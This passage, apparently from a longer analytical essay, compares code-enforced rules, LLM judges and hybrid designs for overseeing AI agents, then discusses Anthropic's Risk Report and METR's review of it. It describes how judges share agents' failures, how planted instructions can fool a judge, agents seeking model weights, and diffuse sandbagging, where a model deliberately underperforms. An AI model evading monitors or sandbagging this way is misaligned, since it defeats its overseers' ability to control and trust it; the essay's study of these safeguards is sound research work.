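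Supporters of the proposal can also reply that AI will help write the world models, as it has with proofs, and they may be right. But a small program can check a proof of any length, and there is no equivalent for a world model. People have to compare the model with the world, and they won't read every fact if it contains millions. ConceptNet's false link from food to animal went unnoticed until an example had a hamburger crossing the street. So the main disagreement is about how much of the danger from agents involves things that a formal model can describe accurately. Such a model can cover most of the danger with refunds and file permissions, but very little of it with persuasion or bad medical advice.

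### Rules for hard limits, judges for the rest

A less ambitious option, which Hong and colleagues favour, is to use code to enforce every requirement it can and LLM judges for the critical requirements that remain. For example, code would prevent the airline's agent from refunding a flight that the customer has already taken, and an LLM judge would check the agent's messages for invented facts.

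Schneider shows that several halting monitors used together enforce all of their policies, since any of them can stop the program. A judge that can only add denials therefore can't weaken the hard limits, however bad its judgement is. If it can also grant exceptions, it could mistakenly allow actions that those limits forbid.

A judge that can only deny calls may still make the agent nearly useless, as happened in the comparison by Xiao and colleagues. Even a much better judge would struggle with long tasks. If it wrongly blocked one call in a hundred, independently each time, a task with 50 calls would have about a 40% chance of at least one wrong block. The company could have the judge refer doubtful calls to a person instead, but automation complacency would then be a risk, as it was for Uber's operator.

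A more basic objection is that an LLM judge shares the weaknesses of the model it judges. Suppose an agent makes 20 harmful calls, and the judge catches 90% of such calls when its misses are unrelated to the causes of the agent's errors. Two would then get through. But if half of the 20 come from a misunderstanding the judge shares, it misses all ten of those and one of the others, so 11 get through. A company that had measured the 90% on unrelated errors would expect only two.

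There are good reasons to expect the judge and the agent to share some failures. The judge may come from the same developer as the agent, or be the same model, and it has to read some of the same text. An attacker who can plant instructions for the agent can therefore plant some for the judge as well. Because its job is to interpret text, the judge can't ignore these instructions the way LeanGuard can.

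The size of the overlap is much less clear. LeanGuard's judge graded its own conversations, but Sankar and colleagues did not measure how often it made the same mistake as agent and as judge. Using a different company's model as the judge might reduce the overlap, although models trained on similar text may well make similar mistakes.

Symbolic rules can have this problem too, because language models now draft many of them. The compiled airline policy and its hand-written reference contained the same mistake about cabin changes. But a faulty rule stays the same from one call to the next, so a person who finds it can correct it once, whereas an attacker can try a hundred wordings on a judge and needs only one to work.

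This makes the hybrid the most convincing of the three positions for agents in use today, mainly because it requires the least of each part. It offers no guarantee for requirements that depend on the judge. These might make up a quarter of a domain-specific agent's requirements, based on the three policies above. Nobody has made a comparable count for general-purpose agents, but the share is probably much larger.

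### Oversight at an AI company

Anthropic also uses a roughly hybrid approach to oversee its own agents. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that its models might act against the company's intentions in high-stakes settings. Some of the safeguards it describes can block an action, such as sandboxes, reviews of code changes, and classifiers (learned models that sort outputs into acceptable and unacceptable). Others are asynchronous and examine an agent's actions afterward. The sandbox is the closest of these to a symbolic guardrail.

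Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for the evaluation nonprofit METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They put less weight on the safeguards or the models' training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

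Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. The review covers the safeguards as a whole and does not compare symbolic ones with learned ones.

If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capabilities, keeping it low will depend more on safeguards as models improve. Symbolic rules can provide some of these safeguards, particularly for irreversible actions. A sandbox can keep an agent away from the systems that store a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), whatever its reasons for wanting them.

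Other threats involve no single action that a rule could flag. One is diffuse sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does slightly worse than it could across many tasks. Anthropic treats it separately from other reversible harms. An agent might choose slightly worse experiments for months while running only permitted commands. Detecting this would require comparing its work with the work it was capable of, which no single run shows.
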